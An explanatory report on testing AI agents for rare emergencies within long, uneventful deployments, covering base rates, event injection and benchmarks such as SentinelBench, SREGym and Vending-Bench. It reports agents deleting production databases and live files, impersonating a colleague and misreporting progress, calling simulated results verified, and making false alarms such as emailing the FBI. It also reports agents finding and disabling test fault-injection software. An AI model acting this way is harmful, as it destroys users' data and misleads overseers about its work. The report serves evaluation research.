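# Testing AI agents on rare critical moments in long, uneventful deployments

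## Why are rare critical moments hard to test?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking a series of actions with tools, with little human direction. Companies leave some agents to work for long periods on jobs that are nearly all routine, such as checking servers or sorting email. Occasionally, such an agent faces a decision that can cause or prevent serious harm, and its developer wants to know beforehand how the agent will handle it. This is difficult to test because such decisions are rare and follow long stretches of uneventful work, which may itself change how the agent responds.

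### Agents, trajectories and context windows

Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an AI agent can also write and run code, manage files and complete tasks across several applications. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* explains that because people oversee agents less closely, agents have more room to misread what people want. Some agents already do little but monitor. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic sorted nearly a million actions taken by its customers' systems into groups. One group ran automated health checks on computer systems, and another read incoming email and alerted an operator to urgent messages. On a scale of 1 to 10, Anthropic's model Claude rated both groups high on autonomy (8.0 and 7.5) and low on risk (1.1 and 1.7). Those risk scores are averages, so they would look the same even if one health check in 100,000 mattered enormously.

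A trajectory is the full record of what an agent saw, wrote and did during one run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

A long trajectory can contain very little that matters. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was located. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Only two of the run's 98 actions changed anything outside the agent.

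The context window is the text a model can take into account at once, including the record of its own earlier work. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers, compares it to working memory. Every message and tool result adds to it, and as it nears its limit, the software can condense the older parts into a summary. When an emergency comes after weeks of work, the agent's window therefore contains either a mass of routine text or a summary of that text, which may omit a detail that now matters.

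### What a critical moment looks like

A critical moment is a point in a run where one decision can cause or prevent serious harm. The quiet stretch is the routine part of the run before, between or after such points. For example, a disk may start to fail an hour before a scheduled job deletes the only other copy of its data, a familiar supplier may ask for payment to a new bank account, or a log may contain one warning among thousands of normal lines. These moments may not look dramatic to the agent. Anthropic classed only 0.8% of the actions in its sample as irreversible, but a single irreversible action can be enough to cause serious harm.

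According to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents, a coding agent misinterpreted a routine task at PocketOS, a rental management platform company, and deleted the production database and backups. The deletion led to a 30-hour outage.

Another case shows that a good record may reveal little about what an agent will do next. In September 2026 a developer reported that the coding agent Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, adds that the developer had set eleven recovery tasks and the first ten went well. The eleventh involved rebuilding a test copy of the project, which contained 614 folders that were really pointers to the developer's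 working files. While clearing out the old copy, the agent followed the pointers and deleted what it found there. Both articles rest on the developer's own account.

### Two factors of risk

How many such failures to expect depends on two quantities. One is the base rate, or how often critical moments occur. The other is the probability that the agent mishandles a critical moment, given everything that came before it. For a fleet of agents over some period:

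expected failures = number of critical moments × probability of mishandling each one

An agent that looks after a company's servers might perform 2,000 actions a day, meet one emergency every 50 days on average, and mishandle 2% of those emergencies.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies per action | 1 ÷ (2,000 × 50) | 1 in 100,000 |
| Emergencies a year among 1,000 such agents | 1,000 × 365 ÷ 50 | 7,300 |
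| Mishandled emergencies a year in that fleet | 7,300 × 0.02 | 146 |
| Average wait for one failure | 50 ÷ 0.02 | 2,500 agent-days |

Suppose an agent fails once every 2,500 agent-days on average, where an agent-day is one agent working for one day. A developer who runs ten copies will wait an average of 250 days for the first failure, while a fleet of 1,000 will produce one every two and a half days. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that, because people use language models at such scale, events that nobody observed during development are likely to become prominent after release. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) argues that rare events can dominate safety concerns as agents act for longer without sustained oversight.

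For systems that act only in an emergency, such as fire suppression, safety engineers have long distinguished how often the system is needed from the probability that it fails when needed. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) describes how one industrial standard expresses this. Engineers state a probability of failure on demand for equipment that faces at most one demand a year, and a failure frequency per hour for equipment that faces more. The server agent faces 7.3 emergencies a year, so it would get an hourly figure of about one failure in 60,000 hours. An agent that met a tenth as many emergencies and mishandled 20% of them would get the same figure, even though the two agents need different remedies.

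*Probabilistic Model-Based Safety Analysis* (2010) uses an engineering model in which a component can fail only at a step where a demand arises, with the same probability, *p*, for every demand. A single number is too simple for an agent, because its record of earlier work is part of the input to each decision. Its failure probability is better written as *p*(*h*), where *h* is the history up to that point. The 2% in the example is then an average of *p*(*h*) over the histories that agents have when emergencies occur, some an hour long and others seven weeks long.

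The example treats all emergencies as equally severe. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) account for severity by multiplying the probability that an agent breaks a safety rule by the expected harm when it does. They also keep safety out of their overall reliability score. They argue that an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% should not score highly just because the catastrophes are rare.

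### Noticing, judging and acting

An agent can mishandle an emergency at several points. Suppose a disk report shows a rising count of read errors, and a cleanup job is due to delete the other copy of the data at midnight. The agent has to notice the count among the other lines, judge that the disk may fail and that the cleanup job is therefore dangerous, and stop the job or alert a person before midnight. If a test records only whether the data survived, a developer cannot tell which of these steps went wrong.

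Trajectories can help show where an agent's response to a critical moment breaks down. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents share a task. In 68 of them, the trajectory contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 41 of those 68, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, which suggests a failure to notice. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on; one checking agent remarked that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the results as verified. Agents acted on the evidence in only 7. These counts are uncertain because an agent may notice something without writing about it, and because a language model classified the runs and nobody checked whether its classifications matched human judgments. Wang and colleagues also selected runs that had failed, so the counts indicate where responses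 break down but not how often they do.

The whole response then falls into one of a few categories from the study of human watchkeepers. A hit is a response to a real critical moment, a miss is a failure to respond to one, and a false alarm is a response when there is no critical moment. An agent can score a hit and still fail, for example by raising the alarm about the disk and then restoring the wrong backup. The 2% in the example covers these botched responses as well as misses.

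Even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms, because most of an agent's actions are routine. If the server agent raised a false alarm on one routine action in 1,000, its operators would get two a day and about 100 for every real emergency, and they would probably stop reading the alerts. Anthropic advises developers to test both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it should not, because one-sided tests produce one-sided agents. For example, an agent that shut everything down at every unusual log line would score perfectly on a test made only of emergencies.

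### Why the two obvious tests fall short

A short test starts a fresh agent directly in front of an emergency and repeats this with variations. If the agent failed 2% of the time, 5,000 short runs would yield about 100 failures, which is plenty to study. But the test measures *p*(*h*) for an almost empty history, and the value may differ after seven weeks of disk reports. Suppose, for illustration, that a fresh agent mishandles 0.5% of emergencies. The developer would predict about 37 failures a year in the fleet, but the actual number would be 146. The short test also makes the emergency easy to notice, since nearly everything in the context window concerns it.

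Adding faults to existing tests does not by itself solve this problem. Rabanser and colleagues injected tool failures with a fixed probability of 20%, and most of the 14 models they tested coped about as well with the faults as without them. This is useful to know about ordinary technical trouble, but faults that frequent are routine, so the result gives little guidance about a warning that comes once in 100,000 actions. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) calls for replacing curated benchmarks with tests that deliberately target rare events, such as rare grid events for agents that help run power systems. This would help, but a developer could do it with short tests, and test length matters too. In 2026, OpenAI paused internal access to a long-running model after failures that its pre-release tests had not captured, as it reported in *Safety and alignment in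 an era of long-horizon models*.

The alternative is to let the agent do its ordinary job, or a faithful simulation of it, and wait for an emergency. This keeps the quiet stretch, but usually no emergency occurs. If emergencies arrive independently and at a steady rate, a week-long run of the server agent has about an 87% chance of containing none. A hundred such runs would take 1.4 million actions and contain 14 emergencies on average. The expected number of failures among them is 0.28, so the runs would most likely show no failures, even though the agent would fail 146 times a year across the fleet.

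### Expected and unexpected events

Whether the agent knows what to look for also matters. A failing disk is an expected event if the agent's instructions tell it to stop deletions when a disk reports errors. An unexpected event is one that nobody told the agent to watch for. For example, the backup program might have written empty files for a week while reporting success each night, and the only sign would be the file sizes in a directory listing.

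*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer et al., 2026) suggests how large the difference could be between how often agents come across useful information and how often they use it. The researchers planted the complete solution to each task, labelled as such, in the agent's working environment. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents came across the solution in 79–81% of runs and opened or used it in 37–50%. On AppWorld, a set of everyday chores in simulated apps, one model saw a help page for a command offering the full solution in 97.5% of attempts, but called the command in 0.5%.

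A planted answer differs from an emergency, and an agent might leave one unused because using it resembles cheating. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the effect of instructions in the same experiment fits the distinction. On Terminal-Bench, the agent used the planted solutions most when Engländer and colleagues required it to investigate every file it discovered. More reasoning also helped. One model used 18% of the solutions it came across at its lowest reasoning setting and 46% at its highest. Even with the best combination of settings, the agent left most of the solutions unused.

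Good results on disk failures that the instructions describe are therefore weak evidence about how the agent will handle the empty backups. Describing more events in the instructions does not solve this problem, at least not within the same test. Once the instructions tell the agent to check backup sizes, empty backups are an expected event, and a test of unexpected events needs another fault that the instructions do not cover.

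## How can a test place one critical moment inside a long quiet run?

Developers can cause an emergency during a test instead of waiting for one. The agent first works through a quiet stretch in a simulated environment, and then a script makes a disk fail or a backup stop. This method, which engineers call event injection, keeps the history that a short test leaves out and guarantees an emergency that would probably never happen in a realistic run.

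Many safety tests for agents present a risky situation without a long history before it. For example, *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents in 1,072 risky scenarios and found unsafe behavior in 47.1% of episodes on average. One category covers "long-horizon instability", but episodes lasted at most four turns in the main experiment and ten in a follow-up with 180 scenarios. The results describe agents under immediate pressure from a simulated user, a different situation from reading disk reports for seven weeks.

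To include the quiet stretch, a developer has to decide where the history comes from, when the event happens, how fast the simulated clock runs and how many runs contain no event.

### Where the history comes from

The most faithful method is to have the agent do all the routine work itself. The history then includes the agent's own notes, summaries and mistakes, some of which can matter later. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of failures in a working agent system, describes an agent that finished handling an alert and wrote "task complete" notes in a file named HEARTBEAT.md. The system reserved that file for control instructions, and any text in it switched on a mode in which the model gives only a bare acknowledgement if nothing needs attention. A developer writing an artificial history would be unlikely to think of this hazard, which the agent created through ordinary work.

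The drawback is the number of actions required. The server agent takes 98,000 actions over seven weeks before it reaches a single decision, so a test with 5,000 emergencies would need 490 million actions.

A ready-made history requires almost no resources. The developer takes a log from another model, or writes one, and places it in the agent's context window as if the agent had produced it. But the agent may behave differently because the text is not its own. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* by inserting text into models' earlier output. They chose questions on which a model had a stable preference, such as whether it preferred independent or blockbuster games, and inserted an answer that favoured the other option. When asked whether somebody had inserted text, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9–35% of the insertions, depending on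 the method, and never disowned text it had written. It also often returned to its usual answer without reporting anything odd, so a ready-made history can change an agent's behaviour even if the agent never objects to it.

The effect also varies with the kind of record. Claude Opus 4.5 was fairly good at telling other models' coding work from its own but near chance on chat logs, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. A developer therefore cannot assume that a history that passes as genuine with one model will pass with another.

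One compromise is to restart the agent from a saved point. The agent works through the quiet stretch once, and the developer saves its context window, its notes and the state of the servers. Thousands of copies can then start from that point, each facing a different emergency. The saved servers have to work when they restart. In *SREGym*, a benchmark for agents that repair computer systems, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) warn against testing agents on recorded readings, which an agent can only search for clues. On a live system, it can try something and watch what happens.

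Saving and reloading can leave traces too. When Wang, Mahajan and colleagues reloaded GPT-5.2's messages, the testing software added hidden formatting tags. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a clue to who had written the messages, and removing the tags substantially changed the models' answers about who wrote them. A developer should therefore compare the exact text the model receives before and after a restart.

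A statistical problem remains, because all copies from one saved point share a history. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all histories leave the agent with a 4% chance of mishandling an emergency and the other half leave it with no chance at all. The average is 2%, but 5,000 restarts from one history would give a result near 4% or exactly 0%. With *K* separate histories and *M* restarts from each, the uncertainty of the estimate is:

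variance = (variance of *p*(*h*) between histories) ÷ *K* + (average of *p*(*h*) × (1 − *p*(*h*))) ÷ (*K* × *M*)

Extra restarts reduce only the second term. In this example, 5,000 restarts from one history leave a standard error of 2.0 percentage points, as large as the rate being estimated. Spreading the same 5,000 restarts over 20 histories reduces it to 0.5 points. Producing those 20 histories takes about 2 million actions, 0.4% of the actions needed to run every quiet stretch in full.

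### When the event happens

If the emergency always comes at the same point, a developer learns only how the agent behaves at that point, and an agent that has seen the test in training may anticipate the emergency. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Microsoft Research and the University of Florida, shows how to vary the timing. Agents watch simulated web pages and respond when something happens. The benchmark has 100 tasks in ten applications, including email, calendars and stock trading. One task is to watch a music site and "like" any new song whose lyrics mention a subway.

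Each task has an event script, a file that contains:

- the agent's instructions;
- the starting contents of the application;
- a list of events and their times;
- a database query that checks the result.

For each task, the researchers drew the time of the target event at random between 10 and 600 seconds, with every time equally likely. A coding agent then wrote the instructions and filled the ten minutes with other events from a prepared catalogue, such as unrelated songs or emails. Automatic checks confirmed, for example, that an agent would fail if it reported the target event before it happened and pass if it reported it afterwards.

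The filler events need as much care as the target. In one task, the agent had to report messages about failures in a payment system, but some of the filler messages described errors on the checkout page. An agent could reasonably have reported those, so the researchers replaced them. A test of emergencies with this mistake would record a sensible warning as a false alarm.

Choosing the event's time uniformly at random across the run is a good choice for rare emergencies. If emergencies arrive independently at a steady rate and exactly one falls within a run, it is equally likely to fall anywhere in that run. The weakness is that an agent that knows one event is coming would be certain, after nine quiet minutes of a ten-minute task, that the event was less than a minute away. If a fifth of tasks contain no event, as in SentinelBench, the probability at that point that one is still to come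 falls to about 29%.

The timing of real emergencies is only partly random, however. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark for agents that keep online services running, cites a study of a large cloud service in which code and configuration bugs accounted for 39.5% of serious incidents. Many such bugs arrive with an update. A test of the server agent should therefore place some emergencies shortly after software changes, when the agent has other things to check.

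### How fast the clock runs

Developers can stretch a test to make the agent wait longer, or compress it to save time. SentinelBench does this with a single setting that divides the time of every scripted event by a chosen number. A ten-minute task lasts 40 minutes at a setting of 0.25 and five minutes at a setting of 2.

Speeding up the simulated clock makes a test unfair if the model's thinking doesn't speed up with it. At 100 times normal speed, a model that thinks for 30 seconds loses 50 simulated minutes. If the server agent has a simulated hour to stop the cleanup job, it may run out of time in the test when it would have had enough in deployment.

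Some simulations avoid this by stopping the world while the model thinks. *ARE* (2025) describes how Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, advances time only when the agent acts and delivers new events once every simulated morning. This makes the test cheap to run and easy to repeat, but an emergency can't get worse while the agent decides what to do. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated smartphone whose clock keeps running while the model generates its answer, which can change the results greatly. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had the best overall score, 42%, but according to Maldaner and colleagues it completed none of the tasks that depended on timing. These results are old, since GPT-5 dates from 2025, but a test with a stopped clock could not have revealed this weakness.

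Gaia2 can also jump to the next scheduled event when an agent goes to sleep. A sensible test of the server agent would skip idle time during the quiet stretch and return to normal speed before the emergency. The whole environment has to follow the same clock, though. Maldaner and colleagues point out that web browsers use the time to check security certificates and to display labels such as "posted 5 minutes ago". Servers also use it to run scheduled jobs and timestamp logs.

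A long wait can add little to an agent's history. If an agent sleeps for six hours and wakes once, its context window barely grows. In SentinelBench's ten-minute tasks, GPT-5.4 made a median of 6 tool calls with one waiting tool and 19.5 with another. The server agent, at 2,000 actions a day, makes 6 calls in about four minutes. Test reports should therefore give the length of the quiet stretch in actions as well as hours.

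### Runs in which nothing happens

In a no-event run, the critical moment never comes. SentinelBench has 20 such runs among its 100 tasks, two in each application. Their instructions look like those of the other tasks, and the agent succeeds only if it is still working or watching when the simulation ends.

Without no-event tasks, an agent could score well by guessing. In SentinelBench's 38 passive tasks, the agent only has to notice an event and report it, and a report counts at any time after the event. An agent that always reported success after nine and a half minutes, without looking at the page, would pass about 95% of these tasks, but it would fail every no-event task. Its guessing would also show up in its reaction times, because most of its reports would come minutes late.

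An agent that never reports anything passes every no-event run, so the results need to include runs both with and without an event. GPT-4o passed all 20 no-event runs with one tool but noticed and reported the event in only 53% of passive tasks. A later section covers how to weigh misses against false alarms.

Runs with no event are expensive because the agent has to reach the end of every one, so developers are likely to include too few of them. Even SentinelBench's 20% is unrealistically low, since the server agent meets no emergency on about 98% of days. An agent that finds an event in four runs out of five has good reason to expect one, much as pilots expect something to go wrong in a simulator.

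### What SentinelBench measured

The other 42 tasks are active, meaning the agent must act to find the information or respond to it, such as by opening each conversation to look for an attachment. Success depends on the final contents of the database. For example, the right message must exist and the agent must have opened it.

Reaction time is the number of seconds between the target event and the agent's report that it has finished. The clock starts when the agent opens the first page, so the time the software takes to start is not counted. Cost is the dollar price of the text the model reads and writes, at the provider's rates.

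Maldaner and colleagues tested three models with two waiting tools. The sleep tool pauses the agent for a chosen number of seconds. The wait tool takes a condition, such as the arrival of a new email, and compares the page's text with an earlier copy once a second. It calls the model only when something new appears, to check whether the condition is now true. The researchers tested the strongest model, GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced, at two task lengths.

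| GPT-5.4 | Wait tool, 10 minutes | Sleep tool, 10 minutes | Wait tool, 40 minutes | Sleep tool, 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 75% | 68% | 69% | 56% |
| Median cost per task | $0.23 | $1.17 | $0.48 | $4.65 |
| Median reaction time | 51.7 s | 42.3 s | 54.8 s | 38.9 s |

The cost difference is clear. Agents with the sleep tool usually slept for only 5–10 seconds at a time or not at all, so they kept calling the model while nothing changed. The difference in success is less certain. With 100 tasks, a gap of seven has a standard error of about six, and the gap of 13 in the longer tasks is roughly twice its standard error.

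In the ten-minute tasks, GPT-5.4 passed 19 of the 20 no-event runs with the wait tool but only 14 with the sleep tool. According to the logs, it sometimes stopped early and reported that it had not found what the user wanted, even though its job was to keep watching. In the 40-minute tasks, most failures with the sleep tool were early stops like these. With the wait tool, the agent was slightly more likely to miss the event and keep watching until time ran out.

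If the server agent checks the disks for three days, reports that they are healthy and stops, it will miss the failure on the fourth day. A short test cannot detect this kind of early quitting because the emergency is there from the start. The experiment does not show why longer tasks led to more quitting, since the agent had both waited longer and accumulated more checks in its context window.

On active tasks, agents completed about 25 of 42 with the sleep tool and 21 with the wait tool. One plausible reason is that the wait tool monitors the text of a page, but in many active tasks the relevant information appears only after a click, so an agent can end up waiting for a change that the page will never show. Developers should therefore test an agent with the same waiting tools it will use after release.

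Reaction times cover only successful tasks, so an agent that catches only the easy events can look fast. GPT-4o with the wait tool had a median of 22.8 seconds, less than half of GPT-5.4's, but it completed only 48% of tasks. Clark and colleagues avoid this bias in SREGym by counting every run that times out as the maximum 1,800 seconds, which raises the average.

SentinelBench is structured like the server example, but its instructions name the event that the agent has to notice, so every event is expected. Most events are also mild, such as a post reaching 100 likes, and they usually remain visible after they happen, so a late agent can still succeed. *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents*, the researchers' summary, gives buying a stock during a brief price dip as an example of the urgent tasks that the benchmark lacks. The event times are artificial, and 40 minutes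 is far shorter than seven weeks. The results show that agents may stop watching, but they don't show how often an agent would miss a real emergency after a long deployment.

### Surprise faults in on-call benchmarks

Benchmarks for on-call work are closer to the server agent's job. Several put an agent in charge of a running system and damage that system, but they differ in how much information they give the agent and in whether the system is ever healthy.

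| Benchmark | How the agent learns of an event | Harmless events or quiet time | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelBench | Instructions name it, and the agent checks web pages | 20 of 100 tasks have no target event | Real time, with adjustable speed |
| Gaia2 | Apps send notifications | Spam and random tool errors in some scenarios | Runs while the model thinks |
| SREGym | The task is to solve an incident | Brief harmless disturbances in some runs | Real time, with a 30-minute limit |
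| SRE-Marathon | Alerts may appear, with no notice of a new fault | 30 minutes without new faults at the end | Moves forward each time the agent is active |

SREGym has 90 problems, each with at least one real fault. In some runs, Clark and colleagues added two harmless disturbances every five minutes, such as a program that crashed and restarted by itself. The agents identified the real fault less often in these runs, with Claude Code's rate falling from 72.6% to 62.6% and Codex's from 70.0% to 59.3%. In the trajectories, agents treated the first plausible anomaly as the cause, and some even found evidence of the real fault and ignored it. The server agent could make the same mistake, because its quiet stretch also contains many harmless oddities. But SREGym's agents know that something is wrong, so the benchmark doesn't test whether they would have noticed it unprompted.

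One SREGym problem closely resembles the failing disk. In it, a machine returns occasional errors when programs read from its disk. Claude Code and Stratus, an agent built for this work, each attempted the problem three times, and no diagnosis scored above 0.22 out of 1. Even with no quiet stretch before the errors, the agents noticed the trouble but blamed the application's code, and none suggested checking the disk.

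In SRE-Marathon, Tian and colleagues wake the agent every 120 seconds and give it the full history of alerts, but never announce a new fault. Each fault lasts 4 to 12 minutes before the test software removes it. Several faults are usually active at once, so the agent has to work out which alerts come from the same fault. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, and no method repaired more than 2.4% of faults in time. The researchers chose inexpensive models, so stronger ones might do better.

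The faults come much faster than they would in a quiet deployment, though. About 60 arrive in the first hour, or one a minute, while the server agent's emergencies come once every 72,000 minutes. When Tian and colleagues gave one agent only five faults and left each in place until the end, it repaired half of them, compared with 0.6% in the full test. The shorter runs also differed in other ways, so the number of faults may not explain the whole improvement.

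The last 30 minutes of SRE-Marathon contain no new faults, and all the earlier ones should be gone by the final ten minutes. Two methods still attempted an average of at least one change to the system each time they woke. Over the whole test, nearly half of their actions touched no service with an active fault. The main score does not penalise this directly, but the researchers also run the same faults with no agent and compare the harm to users. One method made the service about 50% worse than leaving it alone. The server agent needs the same comparison, because an agent that restarts healthy machines can do more harm than the faults it is looking for.

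*AIOpsLab* (2025), an earlier benchmark, includes two detection problems in which nothing is wrong. Both include a direct question about whether a fault exists, which tests judgment fairly but prompts the agent to look. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey, lists ORCA-bench, which has 1,079 graded on-call tasks on a live system. The survey warns that an agent can appear more accurate by attempting only easy incidents or by passing unresolved work to human operators. None of these designs combines a long, mostly healthy period with a single unannounced fault.

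### A test for the server agent

The following design combines these methods for the running example. The numbers are illustrative, but they show that the test is affordable.

1. **Create the quiet stretches.** Run the agent for 50 simulated days in each of 20 simulated companies, with different routine work and no emergencies. This takes 2 million actions. If each action needs ten seconds and the simulation skips idle time, 50 days take less than 12. Save the agent and the servers at the end of every day, which gives 1,000 saved points.

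2. **Restart with an emergency.** Start four copies from each saved point and let each take 400 more actions, or nearly five hours of work. Begin the emergency at a random point in the first 300 actions, and give the agent an hour before a cleanup job deletes the last good copy of the data.

3. **Restart without one.** Start four more copies from each point for the same length of time. In half of them, include something that looks suspicious but is harmless, such as a rise in disk errors during a planned equipment test.

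4. **Add fresh agents.** Restore the same servers another four times, cause the same emergencies, and give the job to an agent with the same instructions and no history. Any difference from the experienced agents then comes from the history, because everything else is equal.

Half of the emergencies should be expected events, such as the failing disk, and half should be unexpected, such as the empty backups. The backup fault has to start after the restart, because a fault that appeared to be a week old could contradict file sizes the agent had already read. Another unexpected event could be based on a real case in *When Errors Become Narratives*, in which a monitoring program stopped and stayed down for seven days because nothing was monitoring it.

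The agent must not be able to see the software that injects the faults. Clark and colleagues found that agents in two earlier benchmarks could locate this kind of software and switch it off. They also recommend creating a real defect instead of imitating its symptoms, so the agent has something to repair.

For each emergency, the developer records whether the data survived, when the agent first opened the relevant report, what it concluded and when it first did something to protect the data. These records separate failures to notice from failures of judgment or action. Reaction time starts at the first visible sign, and every miss counts as the full 60 minutes. The runs without an emergency contain 1.6 million actions, so a rate of one false alarm per 1,000 actions would produce about 1,600 false alarms. The developer should also repeat a sample of emergencies with no agent, to measure any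 damage the agent itself causes.

If the experienced agents mishandle 2% of emergencies and the fresh agents mishandle 0.5%, 4,000 runs of each will produce about 80 failures by experienced agents and 20 by fresh ones. The whole test takes 6.8 million actions, whereas waiting for 80 failures in ordinary operation would take about 400 million. The developer should also calculate the failure rate separately for each of the 20 companies, because if the rates vary widely, 20 histories are too few.

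The developer should also check whether restarting changes the agent's behaviour. To do this, they can let the 20 original runs continue past day 50 without interruption and give each one an emergency. Twenty emergencies are too few to compare failure rates, because the expected number of failures is only 0.4. But the developer can compare how quickly the original and restarted agents open the disk report and how many checks they make. If the restarted agents are clearly more alert, the main test probably underestimates the failure rate.

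## What do benchmarks that simulate months of work reveal?

Some benchmarks already give agents months of simulated work, about as long as the quiet stretch in the server example. They are a type of long-horizon benchmark, a standard test whose tasks need many dependent steps or cover a long simulated period. How far their results apply to a rare emergency depends on what makes each test long.

### Four kinds of length

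The most direct measure of a task's length is the number of steps. The company Andon Labs lists 2,000 turns for its own Vending-Bench 2 and 175 or fewer for other developers' benchmarks, in a slide published by AI Engineer (2026), a conference for software engineers. Counting every step can mislead, because a short task looks long if an agent repeats a failed click 50 times. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) therefore count the fewest actions needed to complete the task. For example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 on a website takes at least eight.

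Developers can also count tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Most runs of the original *Vending-Bench* use around 25 million tokens (Backlund and Petersson, 2025). Token counts measure how much text passes through the context window, but they also rise when an agent simply writes longer notes.

Simulated time can pass with very few actions, as in SentinelBench. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated 180 days of a vending business. GPT-6.1 Sol made the most tool calls, 3,950, which the server agent would make in two days. Vending-Bench 2 simulates a year in 2,000 turns, equal to about one day of the server agent's work.

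The remaining measure is the time a skilled person would need. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses it to calculate a model's time horizon, which *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) defines as the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024. In November 2026 METR reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on its newer tasks. However, the time a person needs is a poor guide to the number of actions an agent takes. In pilot work by Khanal and colleagues, document tasks that take a person 45–60 minutes needed 4–8 tool calls, while software tasks of the same length needed 15–25.

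A 27-hour programming task is long because it is hard and each part builds on earlier parts, whereas fifty days of server checks are mostly uneventful, and most checks have no effect on the next one. If a task needs *H* dependent steps and each succeeds independently with probability *r*, the whole task succeeds with probability *r*^*H*. If the server agent got each action right 99.99% of the time and a single mistake ruined the whole run, it would have an 82% chance of getting through one day and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through 50. In practice, most mistakes on routine checks do no lasting harm, and the result depends on a few actions around the emergency. A long time horizon is therefore weak evidence that an agent will notice a warning after a quiet month.

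### Simple jobs over many days

Vending-Bench, published in February 2025, was an early attempt to test agents on work that is long but not hard. Backlund and Petersson, the founders of Andon Labs, gave an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine to run. The agent finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day. A second agent does the physical jobs, such as filling the machine. Each action moves the simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's final net worth, which is its cash plus the wholesale value of unsold stock.

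None of these jobs is difficult, but results varied widely between runs of the same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the nine models, finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But it increased its net worth in only three of the five runs, and in at least one it sold nothing.

Many of the worst runs began when the agent read a delivery date in a supplier's email and tried to fill the machine that morning, a few hours before the goods arrived. It only had to wait. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead looked for a support team that did not exist and declared the business closed. When the $2 fee continued, it emailed the FBI to report an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, too early, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It then sent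 the supplier legal threats every day, shortening the deadline from 30 days to one second.

These false alarms did more damage than the original setback because the agents stopped looking after the business. Recovery was possible but slow. Gemini 2.0 Flash announced around message 245 that the business had failed, and it didn't realize that the goods had arrived until after message 1,000. It then restocked the machine and made some sales.

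In one variation of the experiment, Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee, but GPT-4o mini did not sell more. It appeared to get stuck in loops, skipping from one day to the next without trying to make sales. These were only five runs of one old model, but they suggest that an agent with nothing urgent to do may stop doing its routine work too.

### Did a full context window cause the breakdowns?

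Running out of memory is one plausible explanation for these collapses. Backlund and Petersson showed the agent only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history and gave it tools for keeping notes. For each model, they compared the average day when its memory filled up and the average day when it stopped selling.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory was full, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its memory filled. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. Backlund and Petersson concluded that growing input alone could not explain the decline.

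However, the correlation depends heavily on one model. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, it rises to 0.81 among the other eight models. Gemini 2.0 Pro's average and worst results are identical, which suggests that its figures come from a single run. Three other models stopped selling within six days of their memory filling. Even a correlation of 0.81 would not show that full memory caused the breakdowns, because a model that takes few actions per day gets through more days before its memory fills or it stops selling.

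A more direct test varied the memory size. GPT-4o mini did worse with 60,000 tokens than with 30,000 or 10,000, but its performance still declined with 10,000. Breakdowns can therefore occur without a large or full context window, although losing old records may have contributed to some of them.

### Current results

Vending-Bench 2 simulates a full year and is less predictable. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists the main additions as hostile suppliers, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at year's end, averaged over several runs.

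GPT-6 Astra leads Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with $15,515 (margin of error $1,074). If one of its five runs had collapsed, the margin would have been much wider, so the breakdowns of 2025 seem to be rare or absent in the best current agents. Agents could still improve a lot, since Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

A newer model does not always run a simulated business better. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than the older Claude Opus 5, which made $11,182. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 and Grok 4.7 averaged $10,537.

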